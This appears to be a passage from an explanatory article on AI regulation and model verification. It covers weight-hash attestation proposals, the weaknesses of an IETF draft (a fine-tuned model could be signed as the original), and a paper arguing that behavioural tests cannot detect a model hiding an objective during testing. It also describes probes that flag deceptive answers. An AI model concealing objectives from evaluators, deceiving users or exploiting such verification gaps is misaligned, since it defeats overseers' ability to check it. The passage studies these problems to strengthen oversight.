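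An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety checks and a way to shut models down. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53 left out both requirements. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, see this as part of a wider pattern. They closely examined seven laws and guidelines from the EU, California, Singapore, South Korea, India, the Council of Europe and the OECD. All seven generally accept behavioural tests as evidence, and four also rely on documentation.

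The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but developers can decline to take part. Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the United States had relied on companies to report their own training compute, without an independent technical check.

None of these laws or arrangements requires a developer to prove that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. A regulator could add such a rule without prescribing a technology. For example, it could require developers to include a hash of the tested weights in every safety report, and to provide evidence that every service uses weights with that hash. Developers could then choose between secure hardware and cryptographic proofs, depending on their model and costs.

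### Standards still in draft

Such a rule would be easier to enforce if companies recorded the evidence in a common format. The OpenSSF signing format covers model files, but it doesn't show which file a server is using. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that extends from the training data to each of the model's answers.

It consists of a chain of signed records, each containing the hash of the one before:

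1. The root of a hash tree covering the training documents.
2. The hash of the finished weights.
3. If the developer rounds the weights, the hash of the rounded file and measurements of the rounding error in each layer.
4. A deployment record, which links a signing key to the deployed weights and includes a report from secure hardware.
5. A signature for each answer, covering the hashes of the request, the answer and the weights.

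A user could start from one answer and follow the records back to the training data. But the chain has no separate record for fine-tuning, so a developer could sign a fine-tuned model as if it came directly from the original training data, and every signature would be valid. The format also doesn't include adapters or hidden instructions.

The listed steps for verifying an answer also don't include checking the hardware report in the deployment record, and comparing the hash of the weights with a list of known models is optional. A user who followed only the required steps would learn that the developer's key signed the answer, but would still have to trust the developer about which model produced it. Both problems would be fairly easy to fix in a later version.

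The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif is its only author and intends it to become a standard, but anyone can submit such a draft, and submission doesn't mean that the IETF supports it. The first version is dated 31 March 2026 and was set to expire on 2 October. Sharif lists parts of the AI Act that the records could help companies comply with, although the Act doesn't require companies to use these records.

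Official European standards are also unfinished. Mayer Brown reports that the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems partly to allow time for the standards. The duties now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They will generally apply to a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly, so regulators will again have to decide which changes are significant.

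### Why behavioural tests aren't enough

Even if a company proves that it serves the tested model, the tests may not support the safety claims people base on them. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during testing can give exactly the same answers as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind may not distinguish them.

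They accept that such tests are adequate for many other claims. An evaluator can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform a task, or measure how often it gives biased answers on a defined set of questions. The problem arises when a regulator or company treats good test results as proof that a model will never deceive its users or try to escape control.

Their argument about evidence is stronger than their claim about what the law demands. They acknowledge that a company may comply through documentation and its own assessments, even if nobody can independently verify its safety claim. So the laws don't necessarily require anything impossible, but a reader could easily mistake compliance for stronger evidence of safety than it is.

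Seth and Sankarapu want companies to let outside evaluators examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. One method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in this activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The experiment required access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators don't normally have. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods aren't yet mature enough to settle the most serious safety questions alone.

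They also suggest comparing a model's internals before and after a stage of training, which could help an auditor look for harmful fine-tuning. The auditor would need both sets of weights and evidence that the declared training produced the second set from the first. For the result to apply to the public service, the company would also have to show that its servers use the second set.
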